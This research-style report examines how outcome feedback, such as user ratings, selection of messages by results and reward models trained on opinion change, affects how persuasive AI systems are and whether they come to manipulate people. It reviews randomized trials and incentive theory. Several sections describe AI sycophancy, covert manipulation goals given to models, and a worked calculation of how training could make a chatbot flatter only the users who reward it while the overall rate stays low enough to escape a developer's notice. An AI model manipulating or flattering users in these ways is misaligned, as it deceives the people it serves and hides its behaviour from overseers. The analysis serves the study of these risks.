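# How much AI persuasion depends on observing its effects on people

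## What an AI system can learn about its effects on people

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most current research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write from huge collections of text. These models can write campaign messages, ask for donations and argue about politics in live conversation.

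A model can do all of this without any information about whether it worked. Its operator can also let it read people's answers, test its messages and keep the effective ones, or train it on a record of who changed their mind. Outcome feedback is any such information about how a system's output affected the people who saw it. The main questions are how much persuasive power this feedback adds and whether it pushes a system towards manipulating people even when nobody asked for that. The answers may depend on the kind of feedback, so this section describes the kinds first.

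### Four arrangements for one chatbot

Suppose a campaign group uses a chatbot to persuade a city's residents to support a charge on cars entering the centre.

In the simplest arrangement, the group describes the policy, the model writes one message, and the group sends it to every household. The model receives no information about how residents react. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) included this format in its experiments. Some of the British participants read a 200-word political message from OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 and could not reply to it.

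Now the group puts the chatbot on its website. A resident tells it that she drives to a hospital for night shifts, when no buses run, and its next message deals with night shifts. This is reply feedback, which is what a system learns from a person's answers within one conversation. The model itself does not change, so nothing it learned carries over to the next resident's conversation. Most participants in the 2025 experiments had conversations of this kind, lasting two to ten turns. A conversation is also usually longer than a leaflet and has room for more claims, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of reading the replies.

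In selection by results, the group instead asks the model for twenty messages, shows each to a few hundred randomly chosen residents, measures support for the charge, and sends out the one that produced the most support. The model still learns nothing from this. The results are recorded in the group's spreadsheet and cover only messages that somebody has tested.

To train on results, the group saves thousands of conversations, along with each resident's opinion before and after. It uses these records to change the model or to build a second program that picks out replies likely to persuade. What worked on last month's residents can then influence how the chatbot answers a stranger's objection, even if nobody has raised it before. A chatbot trained this way still reads what each resident writes back, so the arrangements can be combined.

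### How feedback gets into a model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is the further work that turns the base model into an assistant.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of the company's model training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI considers several things when choosing reward signals, including whether answers are correct,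 helpful and safe, and whether users like them. People cannot score every response by hand, so developers often use a reward model, which learns from past ratings or outcomes to predict how well a new output would score.

Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors applied both methods to persuasion. They fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. Separately, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how far each possible reply would move the participant's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest prediction. Although the reward model didn't change the persuading model's parameters, this still counts as training on results, because the reward model had learned from outcomes and could rank replies that no one had read.

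User reactions can also shape a product without entering its training. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI runs such tests on candidate models before release, which lets it select whole models by their results, as one might select messages. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns.

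### Ratings, clicks and changed beliefs

Surveying every resident before and after a chat is slow and expensive. A deployed product has cheaper signals to hand:

- An approval signal is a person's rating of an answer, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs data from ChatGPT to the reward signals for an update of GPT-4o. The company later wrote that such feedback can favour more agreeable responses, which is one route to sycophancy: telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.
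- An engagement signal is a record of attention: clicks, time spent, replies, return visits.
- A conversion signal records that the person did what the sender wanted, such as buying, donating or signing up. Under OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, an advertiser on ChatGPT picks one event, such as a purchase, and the system uses the predicted likelihood of that event to set its bid for showing the ad. This feedback steers the delivery of ads. OpenAI maintains that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news report on the company's announcement.

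Any of these can feed selection or training. None of them is a measurement of changed belief, which takes an experiment.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran one of the largest. Participants first rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random either to a persuasive conversation, with an AI or a human, or to a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral and non-political. Afterwards everyone rated the stance again. The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

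persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

If residents who talk to the car-charge chatbot finish with an average rating of 57 and the control group finishes at 49, the effect is 8 percentage points (pp). Other things could also move the ratings, such as the day's news or answering the same question twice, but they affect both groups, so the comparison removes their influence. Residents are assigned to the groups at random because those who choose to open the chatbot may already lean towards the charge.

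On a rating scale, an effect of 8 pp is an average shift of eight points, not 8% of people changing sides. If the outcome is signing a petition, 8 pp means eight more signatures per hundred people. In a donation experiment by the same team, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus, so one point was a penny per person.

Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. A system that trains on ratings from the minute after a chat therefore learns mostly from attitude changes that fade.

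People's ratings of a message are easier to collect than this measurement, but they are at best a partial substitute for it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that readers can rate a message as very persuasive and keep their own view. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude after correction for measurement error, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Even this figure may overstate how useful ratings are. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that correlations across individuals cannot show that the better-rated of two messages is more persuasive. For example, residents who favour the car charge may praise any message for it and also report favourable attitudes, which would produce a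 positive correlation for every message without helping the campaign group choose between them.

Clicks are less direct evidence of persuasion. One resident may click on a message because it infuriates her, while another may read it without clicking and sign up a week later. OpenAI tells advertisers that people may act on an ad without clicking it, and lets them have the system count purchases by people who saw an ad but didn't click.

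Whether a changed belief predicts action is more contested. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to people in the UK about real petitions, and measured both support for the petition and actual signing. The correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in a second study. With so few conditions, the true correlation could still be moderate in either study. Older research suggests a closer link. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies, found that the relative effectiveness of messages looks very similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

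In the petition experiments, instructing the model to argue with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. A chatbot trained on signatures might therefore learn to get supporters to sign without getting better at persuading opponents.

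### Feedback that every model inherits

A chatbot that does not see how people respond to its writing can still benefit from the responses human authors saw, because it imitates the writing they kept. Its pretraining text includes speeches, advertisements and fundraising letters whose authors watched the results. Mail-order firms counted the orders each letter brought in and reprinted the letters that sold. Politicians repeated the lines that drew applause and dropped those that did not.

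An AI system can also learn to manipulate people from its pretraining data. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, observe that pretraining data such as novels contain examples of manipulation, often too subtle to filter out, and that a model may reproduce them when given a suitable prompt.

Models also seem able to apply findings from the psychology of persuasion on request. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took their strategies from existing research, such as having people plan how they will act or imagine regretting inaction. A prompt was enough to make the models use these strategies, and participants' reports broadly matched the technique the researchers had asked for.

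Ordinary post-training then adds human ratings, so no experiment on a modern chatbot has a condition with zero feedback. In the 2025 experiments, even the models without persuasion training had been post-trained. The open models had generic chat training on 100,000 conversations, and the rest had their developers' own undisclosed procedures. Those procedures can considerably change how persuasive a model is. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that they assumed were equal in size. The August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.6 pp and the March 2025 version by 11.8 pp. The published data do not show how much of that difference, if any, came from user ratings.

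Experiments can therefore only measure the effect of adding feedback to the unknown amount a model has already absorbed. A small gain could mean that outcome feedback does little to improve persuasion, or that the model already had most of the benefit. This ambiguity contributes to a dispute over whether an AI system needs practice on live people to become an exceptional persuader.

### Capability, pressure and manipulation

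A system's capability to persuade is separate from the pressure its training puts on it to manipulate, though discussions of AI persuasion often conflate the two. The blind car-charge chatbot might be a superb persuader, yet it gains nothing by misleading a resident, because it never receives any result. A companion app that trains on return visits could be under strong pressure to make users feel guilty about leaving, but be clumsy at it. Growing capability can still create an incentive to manipulate, since, as Carroll and colleagues note, a system with little power over people has little to gain from trying to change them.

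Their paper sorts the many existing definitions of manipulation along four axes:

- Incentive: changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would raise the reward the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system's behaviour fits a process of reasoning or planning towards that change and is not an accident. The authors make no claim here about machine minds.
- Covertness: the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
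- Harm: on one account, the person would have been better off had the system not acted.

The car-charge chatbot had an incentive to change residents' opinions from the first day it was trained on results. An incentive alone does not produce the behaviour, since a system may have too little data or training to discover it. Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Influence that a resident knows about is ordinary persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it, and what Carroll and colleagues call coercion if she does not. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because true statements can manipulate too. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can mention some recent crashes. Harm is the hardest axis to measure, because people's views also change without any chatbot, and deciding which changes are bad for them is a political judgement.

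Later definitions of manipulation differ in emphasis. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, focuses instead on the method, and specifically on whether it gets around a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. A chatbot that openly campaigns for the car charge and frightens residents with a distorted statistic meets the second definition but not the first, because its objective isn't hidden. The second definition is more useful for outcome feedback, since a campaign can openly train a system to change opinions and still end up with one that distorts information. Manipulation in this sense is influence that works by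 deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses.

Akbulut and colleagues also measured manipulative behaviour separately from its success. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. How often the model used such techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so a model's rate of manipulation and its persuasive effect can't be reliably inferred from each other. The researchers gave the model its covert goal in both conditions, so the studies don't show whether training on people's reactions could give a model such a goal without instruction.

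## What theory predicts about feedback and manipulation

It is disputed whether an AI system needs to practice on live people to become an exceptional persuader. This matters because a system that doesn't need such practice has less to gain from outcome feedback.

### Does persuasion take practice?

The case for practice is that predicting people is a different skill from changing them. A language model that has read millions of arguments can predict what people tend to say, believe and want. But suppose it reads notes from canvassers who campaigned for the car charge, and the notes show that long conversations usually ended with a changed mind. Long conversations may persuade people, or the canvassers may have stayed longer with residents who were already wavering. Both explanations fit the notes, but the chatbot should keep talking only if the first is true. To find out, somebody has to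 vary the length of the conversations and compare the results. On this argument, AI systems have had almost no chance to do that, since most of what they learn about human reactions comes second-hand, from text and ratings.

Good practice data also takes many hours of conversation to collect. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 elite debaters with a tool that showed how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters' persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 pp, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +2.5. The comparison drew on roughly 2,000 conversations, typically about 14 minutes long, for a total of more than 400 hours. That was not enough to distinguish a useful gain from no gain, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many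 conversations.

If lack of practice is the main limit on AI persuasion, models without persuasion training should do poorly in trials compared with skilled human persuaders. Training them on measured changes in people's beliefs should help a lot, and should keep helping as they train on more conversations.

Chatbot operators' own logs may be a cheaper source of practice data. Some users say they are open to changing their minds, argue with the chatbot, and then write that it has convinced them. These logs record reactions to the model's own arguments, but they have no control group, and people who announce a change of mind may be unusual.

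A rival view is that social skill comes with general intelligence. A model that can work out what someone wants and fears could also work out which argument to try, much as it can solve an unfamiliar maths problem. If so, more capable models should persuade better even if nobody trained them to, and training on the results of persuasion attempts should improve a strong model less than a weak one.

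AI could also out-persuade people by knowing more and writing faster, without much social skill. Hackenburg and colleagues found good evidence for this. Their AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its 4.1 percentage point lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They changed length and delay together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Outcome feedback also shaped this AI, because its instructions to argue with information came from earlier persuasion experiments. If knowledge and speed explain most of AI's advantage, a simple instruction to use more facts should achieve much of what training on results does.

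A small gain from training would not settle the dispute, because there may be a low limit on how persuasive any message can be. People resist attempts to persuade them, and their reactions vary with things a message can't change. The best possible argument for the car charge may be only slightly more persuasive than a good one.

### Practice on simulated people

A developer who can't afford enough practice with people can have models practise on each other. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) tried this with small models, using reinforcement learning to train a version of Llama, Meta's open model, to change the opinions of a larger Llama playing the listener. Training also made the model more persuasive to listeners from two other model families, so at least some of what it learned wasn't specific to the listener it trained with. It remained less persuasive than frontier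 models, though, and all the listeners were language models.

Whether this practice carries over to humans depends on how well the simulated people imitate them. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on topics such as universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models then played each participant. When given the participant's real starting view, five of the six showed no systematic bias in their final opinions. But the simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, and by less each time. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. This is a serious problem for training a persuader, because it needs to learn which of its messages work better.

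Simulators can also be too easy to persuade. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), a plain language model playing the listener moved towards the position of a deliberately naive persuader, while a simulator with an explicit network of beliefs moved slightly away. The choice of simulator also affected which frontier models looked most persuasive. The belief-network simulator behaved more like the human participants, about half of whom barely changed their views, though a language model judged the likeness.

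Some simulators match real users better than others. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that real users who replied to a chatbot pushed back 20.5% of the time after it challenged their position and 8.2% of the time after it endorsed their position. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, while another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to the human pattern. Developers therefore need some human data even to choose a good simulator.

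If practicing on simulated people works, a model trained only on them should persuade real people almost as well as one trained on real reactions. If it doesn't, the model will get better at persuading simulated people but improve little in a human trial.

### Why changing people can pay

Feedback can reward a system for changing people, however persuasive the system is. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning what users like, or by making its users easier to predict, for example by driving away those with unpredictable tastes. They call a change that a system causes in its own input data "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a shift can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes collisions rarer in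 the data it receives.

However, a recommender that learns from each click in isolation is not rewarded for having changed a reader yesterday, so it behaves as if the incentive were absent. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and show that a change to the training method can reveal it. In a toy news simulation, they ran 20 recommenders in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, although the scoring rule was the same. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with more than about 60% accuracy. The researchers also tried rotating recommenders between groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own influence. This worked in simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

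Companies can create the same kind of selection with A/B tests. A developer might train each candidate chatbot only on ratings of single answers, then release the one that brings the most users back after a month. This can favour a chatbot that makes users dependent on it, even though its training never rewarded return visits.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find these incentives by drawing a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, connecting the system's decision, the things it influences and its reward. The system can have an incentive to control a user's opinion only if a path runs from the decision, through the opinion, to the reward. A recommender rewarded for clicks has such a path, because the posts it shows change users' opinions, which affect what they click.

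Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model would predict what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions, so changing those opinions would not increase the reward. This works only if the predictions exclude the effects of earlier posts. By contrast, the persuasion reward model that Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors built rewards changing people's opinions.

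The car-charge chatbot's only task is to change residents' opinions, and its diagram is the same whether it does so with a bus timetable or an invented statistic. If the invented statistic changes opinions more, training on results will favour it, unless something else in the reward penalises false claims. The diagrams contain no quantities, so they can't show how strongly training would favour it.

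A system may also change the standards by which people judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He would score the first one an AI system showed him at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them gets the highest total by converting him, as long as it counts more than two steps.

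Using Bob's original preferences throughout would remove the reason to convert him. But if he had started as a believer, the system would work to keep him one, even if he later had doubts. Using his final preferences would give the system even more freedom to influence him, since the converted Bob approves of his conversion. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to ordinary training on ratings, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. They compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and each could either reward undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that it might do nothing.

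### Short and long horizons

A system's optimization horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards. If a companion chatbot counts only the rating of its next message, it can't learn a strategy that takes weeks to make a user dependent. A longer horizon makes such strategies possible and leaves time for later rewards to make up for early losses, as they do with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. A system with a long enough horizon will have an incentive to change the person if doing so brings a higher average reward in the long run than any policy that leaves them unchanged.

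No single horizon length is safe, because short horizons can also create incentives to manipulate people. A short horizon leaves out later effects, such as the trust a site loses when readers click on clickbait. Only a system that counts later visits has an incentive to avoid clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

How a chatbot learns to persuade depends heavily on when the operator asks people what they think. Training on opinions collected a minute after the chat doesn't penalise claims that a resident will find to be false the next day. Training on opinions collected six months later could penalise those claims, but it could also reward anything that protects a belief from correction, such as teaching residents to distrust other sources.

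### How training amplifies flattery

A simple calculation shows how training can turn a small incentive into frequent behaviour.

If a developer trained a model for reward alone, the model could collapse into repeating a few high-scoring phrases. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal result of this training is:

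new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to where it started, so reward matters more when β is small.

Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving a flattering reply, and users reward flattery by 0.10 more than any other reply. If β is 0.02, the flattering reply's weight is multiplied by exp(0.10/0.02), or about 148, which raises it from 0.01 to 1.48. All other replies together have a weight of 0.99, so the probability of flattery rises to 1.48/(1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%. If β is 0.05, the multiplier is only 7.4 and the probability rises to about 7%.

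| Starting probability of flattery | After training, β = 0.05 | After training, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer can repeat the process, using the trained model as the new starting point. With β at 0.05 and the same reward advantage, three rounds take flattery from 1% to 7%, then 36%, then 80%. Choosing among drafts has a similar effect without changing the model. If the chatbot writes twelve drafts and flattering drafts always score highest, users see flattery about 11% of the time.

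In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply the same formula to agreement with users' false beliefs. Training increases this agreement when agreeable replies are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward replies. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, the effect nearly vanishes. They write that optimization pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases". They trace the bias to the reward, which can be higher for agreement because human raters prefer it.

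Researchers still disagree about how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its existing abilities, and most of the evidence comes from maths and other tasks with checkable answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 maths problems that a model got right only after training. The untrained model solved each of them at least once in 64 tries. In *KARL* (2026), by contrast, a trained agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen, which the researchers took as evidence of new abilities. But sixteen attempts would usually miss a solution that the starting model produces 1% of the time, so some of the gain could still come from training making existing solutions more frequent.

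*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) gives stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. When a model had already learned the component skills, reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, and the trained model outperformed the starting model even at 512 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) found that training helped only when the starting model could already reach some successful answers, so component skills alone were not enough.

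Reward from users therefore mostly strengthens what a model can already produce, though this may include new combinations of old skills. For example, a chatbot that can flatter people and recognise insecurity could combine these skills into more targeted manipulation. The zero in the table is also unrealistic for flattery, since a language model's training text contains so much of it.

### Flattering only the users who reward it

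Most users may dislike flattery. Suppose 98% of them mark it down by 0.1, while the other 2% are gameable, meaning that harmful methods can get positive feedback from them, and reward it by 0.5. If the chatbot flatters everyone, its average reward changes by:

0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.1 = −0.088

Training would discourage that. But if the chatbot can recognise the 2% of users who are gameable and flatters only them, its average reward rises by only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, but its advantage in conversations with those users is the full 0.5. With β at 0.05 and a 1% starting probability, the formula predicts that the chatbot will flatter gameable users more than 99% of the time and everyone else about 0.1% of the time. The overall rate of flattery rises only from 1% to about 2%, so a developer who checks that rate could easily miss the change.

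The chatbot doesn't need to identify gameable users with certainty. If flattery earns a reward of 0.5 from a gameable user and a penalty of 0.1 from anyone else, it raises the average reward in any group where more than one user in six is gameable. When 2% of all users are gameable, a cue such as a remark that the user never decides anything without asking the chatbot would pick out such a group if it were about ten times as common among gameable users as among others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed this kind of targeting in simulated training with 2% gameable users.

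### What the calculations leave out

The rewards and β values in these examples are invented. The examples show that strong amplification is possible, but not how much real users reward flattery or how many users are gameable. Real training also combines several rewards, so a reply that gains approval may lose as much for being inaccurate or unsafe.

Real feedback is also noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which human raters agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. A reward model trained on such data may miss a real advantage, or give high scores to replies that people would not prefer.

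Exploration, or trying different replies to find which ones get more reward, also requires many rated replies. If the reward is the chance of a thumbs-up, an advantage of 0.10 means ten more thumbs-ups per hundred ratings. A developer would need about 100 ratings of flattering replies to distinguish that advantage from chance. If 1% of replies are flattering at the start, collecting those ratings takes about 10,000 rated replies. A flattering reply to a gameable user occurs only about once in every 5,000 conversations.

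For researchers who measure beliefs before and after every chat, 10,000 conversations is a large experiment. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many ratings quickly and at almost no cost. The cost of measuring persuasion well may therefore slow the development of exceptionally persuasive AI but do little to stop a popular chatbot from learning to flatter.

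## Randomized trials of models not trained on persuasion results

Hackenburg and colleagues found that commercial AI models with no extra training were more persuasive than every group of humans they tested, including people who persuade for a living. That result would be surprising if persuasion required practice on people. The four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants, and used models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

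### Against debaters and fundraisers

The weakest opponents were 132 ordinary members of an online survey panel. Another 87 panel members had advanced through a knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The last group was 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations.

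To motivate the experts, the researchers offered £1,000 to the best performer in each expert group. The debaters also chose the ten policy issues that everyone argued about, and had about eight paid hours to research them. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
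| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 pp, for a debater after coaching, which was 4.0 pp below the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

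The canvassers had probably received more outcome feedback than anyone else in the study, since a fundraiser finds out at the end of each conversation whether the person will give. They still changed attitudes less than the debaters did. This doesn't show that their years of feedback were worthless, because they had learned to raise money, presumably mostly in person, and in this experiment they had to change political opinions in writing.

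The donation trial was closer to the canvassers' usual work. Eighteen canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the charity. Participants could donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and its donors also gave more.

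Most of the AI's advantage was temporary. In the follow-up survey five to ten months later, its effect on attitudes had fallen to 1.9 pp. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation trial, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

The contest also took place entirely in text, between strangers, and the humans could not paste in prepared answers. Experts may do better in person or with people who already trust them.

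### What feedback did for the debaters

During the main contest, none of the human persuaders learned how persuasive they had been. Their practice conversations ended without a score, and the tournament entrants found out only whether they had advanced. The 43 debaters who returned for coaching then spent two four-hour sessions reviewing their own scored transcripts. They could see what the AI would have written instead at any point in a transcript, and they could read the AI's instructions.

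The debaters did change how they argued. Their messages became 19% longer and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims, which works out at a rise from about three per conversation to between four and five. Yet their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, a gain that chance could explain. The AI's lead over them shrank by more than that, from 6.0 pp in the first study to 4.1 pp in the second, but about half of the narrowing came from a weaker result for the AI. (The 4.6 pp in the table compares the debaters with the AI's average over three studies.)

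This is direct evidence about outcome feedback, but it is weak evidence about how feedback would affect an AI system, because each debater had only about 20 scored conversations to learn from. A change in someone's rating depends on the person as well as the argument, so a debater can learn little from 20 scores about which arguments work. The reward model in the 2025 UK experiments had more than 2,500 times as many scored conversations.

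The debaters may also have learned what to do but been unable to do it. They could see that the AI sent long replies full of facts almost instantly, but nobody can type that fast. And because they saw the AI's replies alongside their scores, even a large improvement would not have shown whether the replies or the scores had helped.

### Why the models won

The throughput test limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, which removed its lead over the coached debaters. The researchers delayed the messages by an average of 92 seconds and asked for about 51 words per message. Models don't reliably follow word limits, so the researchers adjusted the requested length each day to bring the running average closer to the debaters'. The estimated difference between the restricted AI and the debaters was 0.0 pp (95% CI −1.7 to +1.6).

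The restrictions reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 pp, or almost a third, compared with the unrestricted AI in the same study. Conversations were about the same length, at 6.4 turns with the restrictions and 6.5 without, so the restricted AI had about as many replies to read and answer but less room to write.

With less room, the AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect.

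But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters tied with the restricted AI while making fewer than half as many. They may have chosen their claims better, or had some other skill that the count doesn't measure. The groups also differed in many ways besides the number of claims, so the 89% does not prove that claims caused the effect. The 2025 UK experiments offer somewhat better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned instructions that changed how many claims a model made. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim in those experiments was associated with a 0.30 pp increase in persuasion.

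It isn't clear why more claims would help. Each might add a little, or a long list might look like a strong case. More claims might also make it likelier that one of them addresses what the person cares about, in which case volume could partly replace feedback. A canvasser with time for three points about the car charge has to work out which will matter to a night-shift worker, while a chatbot that makes 37 can cover buses, parking, air quality and exemptions for hospital staff without knowing which of these the worker cares about.

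### What reading the replies adds

The AI could read people's replies throughout these conversations, so its lead over humans does not show how much the replies helped. The 2025 UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included a more useful comparison, between a static 200-word message and a conversation with the same model. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 pp, and a conversation moved them 2.94 pp more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 pp, and a conversation moved them 3.60 pp more. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.

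An unknown part of this gap comes from the extra length of the conversations, which averaged nine minutes and seven turns. Participants also had to state their own views, which could increase persuasion even if the model's replies didn't depend on what they wrote.

In the throughput test, limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages reduced its persuasive effect by more than the difference between a conversation and a static message, even though the AI could still read every reply. The amount of text could therefore matter a great deal, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two results come from different models and participants.

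It is also unclear whether conversations persuade more than static messages because they contain more claims. At 0.30 pp per claim, a conversation would need 10 to 12 more claims than the static message to explain the whole gap, and the average conversation in the 2025 experiments had only 5.6. But the effect per claim may not be constant. In the expert study, the unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the restricted one and was 4.2 pp more persuasive. If tripling the number of claims always had that effect, a conversation with six claims would be 4.2 pp more persuasive than a message with two.

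A cleaner experiment, which none of these trials ran, would give two groups exchanges of the same length but have the model in one group continue a prepared argument regardless of what the person wrote.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, came closer to holding the argument constant. In May 2024 they ran two experiments in the US, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial view, in one of four formats:

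- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that uses questions to draw out a person's own reasons to change.

The researchers had another model summarise each argument in a sentence, and the summaries overlapped heavily across the formats. Any difference in persuasiveness between the conversations and the other formats therefore did not come from different arguments.

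Most formats moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 pp, and the direct conversation was not clearly more persuasive than the generic message. The motivational interview relied most on people's replies, since the researchers told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments. It was often the least persuasive format, and it had no clear effect on immigration attitudes. The 2025 UK experiments had a similar result when they tested deep canvassing, in which the model draws out a person's views at length before arguing. Deep canvassing was less persuasive than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

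Listening therefore seems to have a drawback, because a model makes no arguments in the turns it spends asking questions. These results don't rule out that people's replies help a model that argues throughout.

The American null result may also conflict less with the British result than it seems to. If conversation had added the same 41% to 52% to the American effects of 2.5 to 4 pp, the gain would have been about 1.0 to 2.1 pp. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 pp, so they could have missed a gain at the lower end of that range. Their participants also spent at most a few minutes with the AI, which left less time for conversation to make a difference.

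*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled twelve results comparing language models with human persuaders, eight from one-off messages and four from conversations. It found no significant difference between the two formats in how the models performed relative to humans, but with so few results it could easily have missed one.

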